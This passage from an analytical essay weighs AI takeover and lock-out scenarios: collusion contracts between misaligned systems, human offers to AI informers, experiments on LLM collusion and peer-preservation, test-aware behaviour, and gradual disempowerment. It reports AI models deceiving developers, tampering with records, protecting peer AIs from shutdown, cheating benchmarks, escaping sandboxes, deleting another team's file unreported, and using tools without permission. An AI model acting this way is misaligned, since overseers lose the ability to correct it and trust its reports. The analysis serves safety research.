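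The protection comes later if the sides are unequal. If Agent-5 starts with three units of infrastructure to its rival's one, then at the 30% stage it still has 2.1 units against 1.9 for the successor and the rival combined, and might win by cheating. It has less than they do only after the successor runs more than a third of Agent-5's original infrastructure. Real strength depends on much more than infrastructure, but the weaker side would have good reason to worry about the early stages.

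The weaker side also has to know the successor's real goals. Gatlen compares this to the market for used cars, where buyers can't judge quality, so they distrust every offer. If Agent-5 is much more capable than its rival, the rival may be unable to tell whether Agent-5 has hidden an advantage in the design. Gatlen also doubts that two systems could merge their values quickly, and gives a 90% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its values. The number is only an intuition, but a delay that long would give humans more time to become suspicious and other developers time to build a stronger system.

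Gatlen considers a simpler contract, a lottery that deletes the Chinese system with 80% probability and Agent-5 with 20%. This doubles each side's chance of winning compared with a fight. But the loser would have reason to back out, since even a 10% chance of winning a war is better than deletion, and there is no stronger third party to enforce the result.

AI systems might be able to inspect each other's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's before acting, and neither player could gain by submitting a different one. For example, both players in a prisoner's dilemma can submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. The two programs then cooperate, and a player who switches to one that defects loses the other's cooperation.

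Cooperation based on reading each other's code works much less well for programs that differ. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament of such programs in which code analysis was so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers or more, and its own developers can't reliably read its goals from them. A rival would also need proof that the model it had inspected was the one running. More advanced AI might solve both problems, but for now copies of one model have a large advantage over rivals from different companies.

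The AI Futures Project describes two other ways to keep parties to a deal. In its scenario with several close competitors, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and then forms a partnership with a Chinese model. Neither can seize power alone, so each has a reason to keep cooperating. Mutual dependence is no longer enough when they later make a deal with the United States and its AI, Elara-3, so the parties shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and accept intense surveillance until they have better ways to verify the deal.

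Conspirators can't easily use that second method in secret, so they have to disguise it as an arms-control treaty, as they do in this scenario and in the race ending. If AI systems need physical inspections to trust one another, humans will at least see the inspections and can ask who designed the rules.

### Whether humans could make a better offer

AI systems that plot together have to keep every partner loyal, because humans may need only one of them to reveal the plot. Competition authorities exploit the same weakness in price-fixing cartels by offering immunity to the first member that confesses.

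In the earlier example, four partners with a 60% chance of success each expect 0.15. Humans could try to break up the plot by promising slightly more than 0.15 to the first system that exposes it. If one partner was tempted and the other three found out, they could offer it a larger share. The plot is worth 0.6 in total, and the three would stay for anything above 0.1 each, so they could promise the fourth almost 0.3. If the plot had a 90% chance of success, they could promise almost 0.6.

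Humans could outbid a weak AI plot with a small offer, but might have to give away most of the future to outbid a strong one. This is a reason to make offers early and to let AI systems report plots in confidence, since the plotters can't match an offer they don't know about.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that humans who tried to play rival AI systems against each other would be outbid. It compares them to a clever member of a pre-industrial tribe who tries this with two colonial powers. The powers hate each other, but they share a history and talk constantly, while the tribe gets only an occasional meeting. The powers soon realize what the tribe is doing and make each other better offers. Similarly, AI systems could negotiate much faster with one another than with people, and humans might be unable to check the terms of any treaty the systems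 offered.

The analogy to colonial history is fair, but rivalry between empires sometimes protected weaker states. Siam, which lay between British Burma and French Indochina, lost a lot of territory but kept its independence, partly because each empire preferred a buffer to a border with the other. Humans could benefit from rivalry between AI systems in the same way, as long as the systems remained rivals of roughly equal strength.

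A commenter on the post gives a stronger reply. Partly aligned systems would naturally form a coalition around humans, the commenter argues, and misaligned ones would have to form their own in response. Something like this happens in the AI Futures Project's scenario. Agent-4 and its Chinese partner put their chance of takeover at 10%, so they bargain instead. They get three-quarters of space and leave Earth and the remaining quarter to Elara-3, which acts for the United States and its allies. Humans keep a future only because a capable AI they can trust negotiates for them.

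Without such an AI, people would struggle to make their own promises believable. A system that exposes a plot gives up most of its bargaining power by doing so. It then has to trust its developers not to retrain it, and no court would currently enforce the bargain. A company that wanted AI informers would need a record of keeping its promises to AI systems, and would have to start building that record well before the first serious plot.

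Humans would also have to tell which AI informers are honest, since a misaligned AI could falsely accuse a rival. In the scenario, the US government orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other's alignment. Agent-4 tampers with its own records beforehand and points out everything suspicious in Elara-3's behaviour, so human experts find the results ambiguous. The president still shuts Agent-4 down because it seems more likely than not to be misaligned. People may be able to act on imperfect testimony if they are willing to shut down a valuable system that might be aligned.

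### Experiments with current models

Researchers have begun to test how models from different companies treat each other. *CoopEval* (2026) put six language models into four social dilemmas, a family of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. It then added repeated play, reputation, outside mediators and binding contracts to encourage cooperation. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, the stronger reasoners defected more readily when they played only once. That supports titotal's doubts about alliances. But a long plot involves repeated dealings, and capable AI systems would look for ways to hold each other to agreements.

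In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in open conflict, with choices ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They could bluff by signalling one thing and doing another. This is a useful test of strategic skill, but it provides little evidence about whether the models would choose to be rivals, because the researchers assigned them hostile roles.

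Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) provide the most direct evidence on secret alliances in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*. They had models play two four-player games, one about bluffing at cards and the other about sharing a renewable supply of apples. They offered models either a private channel to one other player or a strategic hint for the two of them, and told them that this advantage was secret and unfair to the others. A model that accepted chose a partner, and the alliance began only if the partner also agreed. They made each offer 500 times to each of four small models and 100 times to each of eight others.

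Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools, the channel and the hint, at least 98% of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, always refused, but they often accepted when a neutral description left out the unfairness. With that description, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hint 49% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern.

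A single unwilling partner blocked many alliances. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 accepted the hint, it chose Claude as its partner 97% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 chose Claude 95% of the time. Claude refused every offer, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers and 5% of DeepSeek-R1's led to an alliance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly chose GPT-4.1, and 97% of its offers succeeded. Differences between companies' models can therefore stop a plot, but only if the plotters approach a model that refuses.

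Instructions to win explain part of this willingness. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed them, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint fell from 100% to 14%, though it still always accepted the private channel. All eight open-weight models behaved as before. Claude's refusals are also hard to interpret, because it turned down fair tools openly available to every player. The victims in these games were other AI players, so the models' readiness to cheat them is equally consistent with the view that AIs will exploit each other and the view that they will unite against humans.

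Another experiment is more relevant to whether AI systems would inform on each other. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers. Each model received information about its past dealings with another AI, then a task that affected whether that AI would be shut down. All eight sometimes misbehaved to protect the other AI, up to 99% of the time in some conditions. They did so even when they recognised it as uncooperative, though more often when it had cooperated. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) quotes Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as saying that the prompt did not mention protecting the other model.

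The models protected their peers even though they had nothing obvious to gain, which weakens the hope that AI monitors will reliably report other AIs out of self-interest. The models may have been imitating the loyalty between colleagues that is common in human writing, in which case developers might be able to train it away. Such loyalty would also be an unreliable basis for a conspiracy, since it might not survive a dispute over how to divide control of the world.

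AI agents have also cooperated outside planned experiments. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had cooperated, about 700 of them in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. However, all of the agents came from one company, OpenAI.

None of these experiments offered a model a reward for exposing another model's plot against humans. Researchers could test this by planting evidence of such a plot, varying the reward and the plot's apparent chance of success, and comparing monitors from the plotter's developer with monitors from a competitor. If the competitor's models reported the plot more often, companies would have a practical reason to use them to watch their own systems. Otherwise, buying AI from several companies would offer much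 less protection than it seems to.

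## Whether high capability, deep trust and weak alignment can occur together

Critics of lock-out scenarios expect a misaligned AI to lie, cheat or ignore instructions while it is still weak enough to stop. They expect people to notice and retrain it, shut it down or refuse to trust it. On this view, a very capable AI might be misaligned or might have the trust of governments and armies, but it would rarely be both misaligned and trusted.

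The joint objection is that these conditions rarely occur together, which could be true even if each were common. Someone who expects superintelligence to take decades, or ordinary training to produce good goals, doubts only a single condition. Suppose half of all capable systems are misaligned, and institutions deeply trust half. If institutions choose at random, a quarter of the systems are both misaligned and trusted. If they trust only aligned systems, none are. If misaligned systems are better at winning trust, the share could be as high as half. The chain rule works in all these cases, as long as the forecaster estimates how often institutions trust misaligned systems in particular.

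### A worked illustration

In this example, 30% of the systems capable enough to attempt a takeover are misaligned, and institutions deeply trust 80% of the systems in which nobody has noticed a fault. The last column of the table is based on the assumptions that the same rate applies to aligned systems and that nobody mistakenly finds a fault in them.

| Misaligned systems that people catch | Caught systems that people treat as faultless | Misaligned and trusted | Misaligned share of trusted systems |
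|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 2.4% | 4% |
| 20% | None | 19% | 26% |
| 90% | Half | 13% | 19% |

In the first case, people miss a tenth of the misaligned systems, or 3% of all systems, and trust 80% of those. In the third case, they miss the same 3% but also overlook the faults in half of the 27% they catch. As a result, 16.5% of all systems are misaligned but seem acceptable, and people trust 80% of them.

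The first case also shows how much the dependence between trust and alignment matters. Institutions there trust 58% of all capable systems, and 30% of capable systems are misaligned. Multiplying these figures would put the share that is both trusted and misaligned at 17.5%, about seven times the correct figure.

Optimists about alignment dispute the 30%. The joint objection is compatible with that number, since it relies on a high catch rate and on people acting on what they find. Defenders of the scenario reply that a capable system may behave well only when somebody is testing it, which would lower the catch rate. They add that competition may lead people to deploy systems with known faults, and that institutions may come to depend on systems they don't have much confidence in and keep using them even after finding a fault.

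These replies call for different remedies. If people ignore half of the faults they find, raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% only reduces the result from 13% to 12%. Cutting the share they ignore from half to a tenth would reduce it to under 5%.

A misaligned system with deep trust would still have to deal with rivals and make its position permanent, so none of these figures is the probability of lock-out. However, the figures apply to each system separately, so the chance that at least one is both misaligned and deeply trusted grows with the number of systems.

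The example also holds capability, trust and alignment fixed, though they would probably change together. More capable systems are more useful, which gives people a reason to trust them, but capability can also frighten people. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI planned to limit the model's most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Some faults may even increase trust, since a minister may prefer an adviser that flatters to one that admits its mistakes.

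### Good behaviour under testing

A misaligned system with long-term goals has a good reason to pass its tests, since failing them could lead to retraining. If more capable systems are better at recognising tests, visible faults will become rarer as the stakes rise, and a clean record will be much weaker evidence of alignment. In the illustration, a system without a visible fault has a 4% chance of being misaligned if people catch 90% of misaligned systems, but a 26% chance if they catch only 20%.

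AISI has found that recent models often suspect they are in a test, which could greatly distort measurements of how often they misbehave. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time otherwise. If it is suspicious in 95% of test scenarios, testers will measure a rate of about 1.5%. If it is suspicious in only 20% of real tasks, its actual rate will be 8.2%.

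Suspicion does not always produce good behaviour, though. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes AISI's simulations with GPT-6 Astra, in which the model invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. It did such things more often than earlier OpenAI models, and attacked even targets it had stated were real. These results reflect badly on the model, but they moderately support the joint objection, because AISI would have found less to report if the model had mastered concealment.

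The case of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is harder to interpret. Anthropic rated its risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But it more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

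The improvement could mean that Anthropic fixed the fault, that the new model is better at recognising the sandbox, or both. Researchers could learn more by comparing scenarios in which the model voices suspicion with those in which it doesn't. If it misbehaved equally rarely in both, suspicion would be a poor explanation for the low rate. The comparison would not be conclusive, because a model can be suspicious without saying so.

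The security startup Gray Swan has tested models from many companies for cheating, which it defines as tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Its benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and it runs each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent told to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

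| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the figures for Google's two Gemini 4 models and for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Faisal reports the others. The figures are uncertain enough that small differences in the ranking mean little. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%.

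Across these models, high capability and weak alignment do not go together. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are the two strongest public models on general benchmarks, and both cheat much less than most of the others. This is evidence against the view that greater capability automatically brings more misbehaviour. However, stronger models may be better at recognising that Gray Swan's scenarios are tests. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so models are unlikely to have memorised them, but a model can recognise a test it has not seen before.

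Small faults would still be common at these rates. If ordinary work offered as many temptations as the benchmark, an agent with a 0.8% rate would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. At 4.1%, the chance would be over 98%. Critics can reasonably take comfort that such frequent cheating would make misalignment easy to see. They can also cite research Anthropic published in August. Faisal reports that models that had learned to cheat in training later showed more serious misalignment, so minor cheating may be a useful early sign.

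But if every AI system cheats occasionally, people who refuse to trust any system that cheats would have to give up AI agents altogether. Otherwise, they have to decide how much cheating to accept, and those who profit from the agents will help set that limit.

### Known faults and the pressure to deploy

OpenAI had to make such a decision in September. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

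Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to Kanchwala's (2026) summary of the interview, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. It had problems staying within its authorised scope and reporting its work honestly. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that the model tried to hide what it had or hadn't done and used outside tools and services without permission.

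This is the strongest evidence of 2026 for the joint objection. Tests exposed a fault in a very capable model, and the developer refused to sell it. The decision was also bad for business, since it came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference and, as Jackson notes, some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

It is less clear how far the example extends. GPT-6.1 Astra lied about its actions in ways that OpenAI's staff could check. A system that hid a long-term goal while reporting every action accurately might have passed both evaluations. OpenAI was also comparing the model with GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. GPT-6 Astra had known faults too, and customers went on using it. AISI published its findings about that model's simulated attacks on the same day that OpenAI confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra.

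The risk also depends on what developers do after they find a fault. OpenAI said it would use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 while working on the failings. If this work corrects the model's goals, detection will have helped as critics hope. If it removes only the signs that the tests detect, the next version will only look safer. Repeated testing can add to the danger. If a misaligned model has a 10% chance of passing each evaluation, and slight changes between versions make the results independent, it has a 27% chance of passing at least one of three.

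GPT-6.2 Astra followed seven weeks after the cancellation and now has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table. The improvement is more likely to be real than cosmetic, because Gray Swan is independent of OpenAI and its private tests would be difficult for a developer to train against directly. The evidence would be stronger with tests of how the model behaves when it is confident that nobody is watching.

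A company could easily cancel a model's public release and keep using the model for its own research, which is how OpenBrain uses Agent-4. In June, the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access one customer at a time (Stan 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). The request shows that a government can withhold trust before any disaster. But approving customers did not stop GPT-5.6 Sol from taking part in the July attack on Hugging Face, because the model acted from inside OpenAI's own tests.

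OpenAI has since closed part of the gap. It says it introduced an alignment evaluation for Astra and similar models that can block even internal use. This is much closer to what the joint objection requires than a rule about public releases. The evaluation's value depends on what OpenAI does when a model fails it but researchers badly want to use the model.

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but worries that the decision was left to OpenAI. The next company may be less careful, and companies trailing the leaders have strong incentives to ignore safety concerns. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide which are safe enough to release. A shared rule would help most with the companies least likely to restrain themselves.

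### Dependence without confidence

Companies and ministries, like armies under pressure from their enemies, can know that a system has faults and still be unable to do without it, perhaps because they have dismissed the staff who used to do the work. How much they entrust to the system then no longer depends on how good they think it is.

If institutions catch 90% of misaligned systems but dependence leads them to keep 40% of the systems in which they have found a fault, the share that is both misaligned and trusted in the illustration is 13%. That is the same share as when people overlook half of the faults. Better evidence would help people who underestimate a fault, but people who already believe the evidence and have no alternative need a replacement system or trained staff.

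Demand for AI grew amid the alarm of 2026. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting. At about the same time, customers were using Astra so heavily that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. This shows that fear of AI need not reduce the use of any one product. But heavy use is weak evidence of dependence, since a subscriber can cancel, and paying for an assistant is very different from letting it run a ministry.

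In November, a public dispute broke out over whether people should ever deliberately hand important decisions to AI. Axios' *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, both said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

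Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

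The reaction supports critics who doubt that people would knowingly give up control. Two competitors saw an advantage in opposing the idea, and the man accused of favouring it rejected it. But some people close to the technology apparently do think a handover could be right, if confidence in the AI were well founded. They would accept deep trust only with strong alignment, so the danger is that they misjudge alignment.

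Amodei's distinction works well for a car, whose passengers choose the destination. It works less well for a task like drafting a national budget, which involves much of what governments do. A government could reject AI rule on principle and still delegate most of its decisions one task at a time. In the race ending, officials keep taking Agent-5's advice because it is good, without anyone asking Congress to surrender to it.

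### Whether warning shots have changed deployment

The joint objection also requires people to learn from systems that fail early, and by August 2026 they had many such failures to learn from. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists the attack on Hugging Face, similar sandbox escapes that Anthropic and Meta had reported, and 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI had recorded during cyber tests. Most of the 19 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. They included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

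OpenAI also paused certain frontier training for two weeks, improved the isolation and monitoring of its models, and then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August. Kanchwala reports that in September OpenAI announced another temporary halt, this time to training its top models on tasks that involve external tools.

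The release of GPT-6 Astra also slipped by some weeks. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and that the company then took extra time on safety. Fortune also reports that OpenAI did not learn of the attack until a week after it happened. More monitoring should therefore catch more failures of this kind, or at least catch them sooner. The week's delay in detection did not prevent recovery in this case, but it could if a system used the time to do something irreversible.

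Other responses were closer to promises. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company confirmed the Astra cancellation, says developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documents would amount to safety cases, the structured arguments about risk that industries such as aviation use. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". It has also said it will advocate international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop. These statements could matter later, but neither commits the company to stopping at a particular point.

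The leading companies responded at different times. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced its August pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

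The LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the explanation for the pause, which is that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, so it was not strictly a response to a warning shot. In one way that makes it better evidence for the critics, because a company slowed down before anything forced it to. A commenter adds that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

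Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, so the delay could set the company back considerably against its rivals while giving everyone else very little extra time.

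Anthropic has also agreed to try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that such a rule would have a larger effect than the pretraining delay if it lasted throughout the period of rapid progress. It would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would postpone the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

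The warning shots have delayed deployment, mostly by weeks, and have led companies to add checks that may last longer. Whether a delay of weeks is enough depends on how hard the faults are to repair. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the right choices can make the risks very small. Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and, because America's lead is much shorter than that, probably an agreement with China.

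In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but considers Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for superintelligence. This position fits the evidence of 2026 well. Visible faults have so far given developers something to test for and time to respond. A company would face a harder choice if its best model failed an alignment test while competitors were a few weeks behind and its own researchers needed that model to maintain their pace.

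## Gradual loss of human influence, and whether a loss would last

Companies and ministries that can't operate without AI might remove people from one decision after another, even if no AI system ever plots against anyone. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this gradual disempowerment in *Position*, a paper for a leading machine-learning conference. They argue that as AI steadily improves, humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, and that the loss could be permanent.

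People would give up power voluntarily and gradually, so this would not be an AI takeover. They would still be locked out if they could never get that power back.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that governments, markets and cultures serve human interests fairly well, though not automatically. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also simply by doing the work the systems need. A government that treats its people too badly loses taxpayers and soldiers, and a company that treats its staff too badly loses them. This protection is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

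Companies would replace workers with cheaper AI, and later replace managers with AI that decides faster. Most people would lose the wages that give them a share of what the economy produces, and humans would make fewer of the decisions about what to produce.

A state that taxed AI companies and used AI for policing and administration would no longer need most of its citizens. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025 that democracy spread mainly through competitive pressure, because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had better armies and more productive economies. Duvenaud thinks this advantage will disappear once AI does the work and the fighting.

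In culture, AI would write most stories and arguments and provide much of people's companionship. Ideas used to need people to spread them, so an ideology that killed its followers or left them unable to work tended to die out. Ideas that AI systems pass to one another could keep spreading even if they harmed people in these ways.

Oil states offer a partial test of what happens when a government needs its people less. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on taxing their people, and many are autocratic. But Norway has stayed democratic, probably because it had strong institutions before it found large amounts of oil in 1969. Norway also still needs its citizens to work, as every other oil state does to some extent, so no country shows what happens when a government needs almost nobody.

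### How the losses could reinforce each other

Companies that profit from replacing people with AI can spend some of the profits on lobbying and advertising, which makes it harder for voters to restrict AI. A government that depends on those companies for revenue has less reason to listen to voters. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that people could use politics to protect their place in the economy, or culture to protect their place in politics.

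Losses that reinforce each other can still level off. Suppose AI initially reduces people's economic influence by 10 points on a scale of 100. Each point they lose in the economy leads them to lose half a point in politics, and each point they lose in politics leads them to lose another half a point in the economy. Their economic loss grows to about 13 points and stops there. If each point leads to a further loss of 0.9 points instead of half a point, the economic loss reaches about 53. If it leads to a further loss of a full point, the loss continues until people have no influence left. Nobody has measured how strong these effects are, so we can't tell from this argument which case to expect.

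Losing influence in one area might instead lead people to gain it in another. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse, and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People who lose their jobs organise, vote and protest. If each point of economic loss led people to gain half a point of political influence, and each point of political influence gained restored half a point of economic influence, an initial economic loss of 10 points would shrink to 8.

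Jedlička also expects people to react before the technology arrives, much as depositors who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. This is a good reason to doubt any scenario in which the public stays calm for decades. But people can react and still lose the political conflict. Duvenaud imagines that 30% or 40% of the population has no work and plenty of time to protest. A government might then restrict protest to survive, and it would no longer need to let people move freely to get to work. People would have a much better chance of winning such a conflict early, while employers and armies still needed them.

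### The objections this route avoids

A gradual loss of influence doesn't require any AI system to keep a secret, so AI can be much less reliable than Agent-5. If a clerk makes a mistake on 3% of invoices, an AI that makes mistakes on 2% and costs less will probably replace the clerk. Slow factory construction is also less of an obstacle, because people build the factories for profit and no plot depends on finishing them quickly. Governments and companies adopt AI to keep up with their competitors, even if they have little confidence in it. There may never be a warning shot, because this scenario doesn't involve an attack.

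Rival AI systems don't do much to protect human influence either. The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that AI systems in China and America would ever collude against humans, and he expects checks and balances to last. In reply, thezvi points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that Kulveit and colleagues never assume collusion. Competition alone could erode human influence, because a company that lets AI act without waiting for people will beat one that doesn't.

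Cowen also asks when humans were ever in control. No person or committee has ever controlled the course of history. But until now every powerful organisation has needed a great many people to cooperate, and thezvi argues that this has kept events roughly compatible with what people want.

Physical friction still affects the timing. People keep some bargaining power as long as a large share of essential work needs them. If it takes 50 years to build machines that need no people, as Lee expects, much of the loss would take that long too. But according to thezvi, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thinks it could take only 5 to 10 years, and thezvi suspects that people could pass the point of no return even earlier.

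A slow decline would also give people time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, suggests leaving much of the problem until it appears, because people will understand it better by then and will have powerful AI to help them. This is sensible for reversible problems, but less so for steps that nobody can undo, such as releasing an extremely capable model for anyone to download.

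### Owners and their AI representatives

People who lose their wages may still own capital. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could take more than half of those wages in tax and give the money to people. The likely result is therefore rule by a small number of humans rather than AI lock-out.

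When Wiblin put a similar objection to him, Duvenaud compared future owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings, who once had absolute power, also became figureheads. Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would not keep a small income from their property forever.

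The aristocrats show that owning most of today's assets doesn't guarantee a share of tomorrow's. But they mainly owned land, while the new wealth went to the owners of factories and railways. People with shares in AI companies already own part of the new source of wealth. They would lose it only if an AI controlled wealth of its own, or if they no longer had any real say over what their companies did.

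If AI systems did control some wealth, small differences in growth would matter a lot. Suppose people own 99% of the world's wealth and AI systems control 1%. People spend most of their income, so their wealth grows by 5% a year, while the AI systems reinvest nearly everything and grow theirs by 10%. AI wealth would then equal human wealth after about 99 years, or after about 34 years if it grew by 20% a year. A 5% annual tax on the AI systems' wealth would prevent this in the slower case, but probably only a government that still answered to people would impose it.

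It isn't obvious why people would let AI own anything. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* notes that an owner can stay competitive by letting AI run a business unsupervised and keeping the profits. thezvi expects many people to set AI systems free anyway, and expects systems that pursue a goal independently to do better than those that have to wait for an owner's instructions. That could weaken ownership in practice without changing anyone's legal rights.

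Aligned AI might help people notice a gradual loss of influence in time. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Ryan Greenblatt argued that if every powerful person had a capable AI that faithfully served them, it would warn them when they were about to lose their power. Shareholders and ministers would then act out of self-interest, so keeping some humans in charge would not require generosity or even much cooperation.

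One of the paper's co-authors replied that even well-advised people can be stuck in a race to the bottom. Each may see where the race is heading and still be unable to stop alone, so much depends on how hard it is to coordinate. Another reply was that leaders may have limited control even now. A chief executive or prime minister gets status and money from an institution and in return mostly does what it requires. If people align AI with the institution instead of its leader, the AI could serve the institution's growth long after that growth had stopped benefiting any human.

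AI advice also helps only as far as people are willing to follow it. A commenter in the same discussion suggested that an AI built to satisfy people's preferences can't supply wisdom they don't want. If half the world's decision-makers let their AI systems negotiate a treaty to end a race but the other half refuse to take part, the race continues.

Greenblatt's argument is a convincing reason to think somebody would keep power, since only a few people would have to take good advice. It gives much less reason to think everyone else would. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* estimates that total disempowerment with alignment solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. If that is right, gradual disempowerment adds only a little to the risk of lock-out when AI is well aligned, and much more when it isn't.

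### What else has to be true

Gradual disempowerment would be complete only if AI became better value than people at almost all important work, including supervising other AI. If power stations still needed human engineers, those engineers could threaten to stop work, and a government would have to bargain with them. The argument for complete disempowerment is therefore much weaker if AI automates 90% of work than if it automates 99.9%, even though the economy might look similar in both cases.

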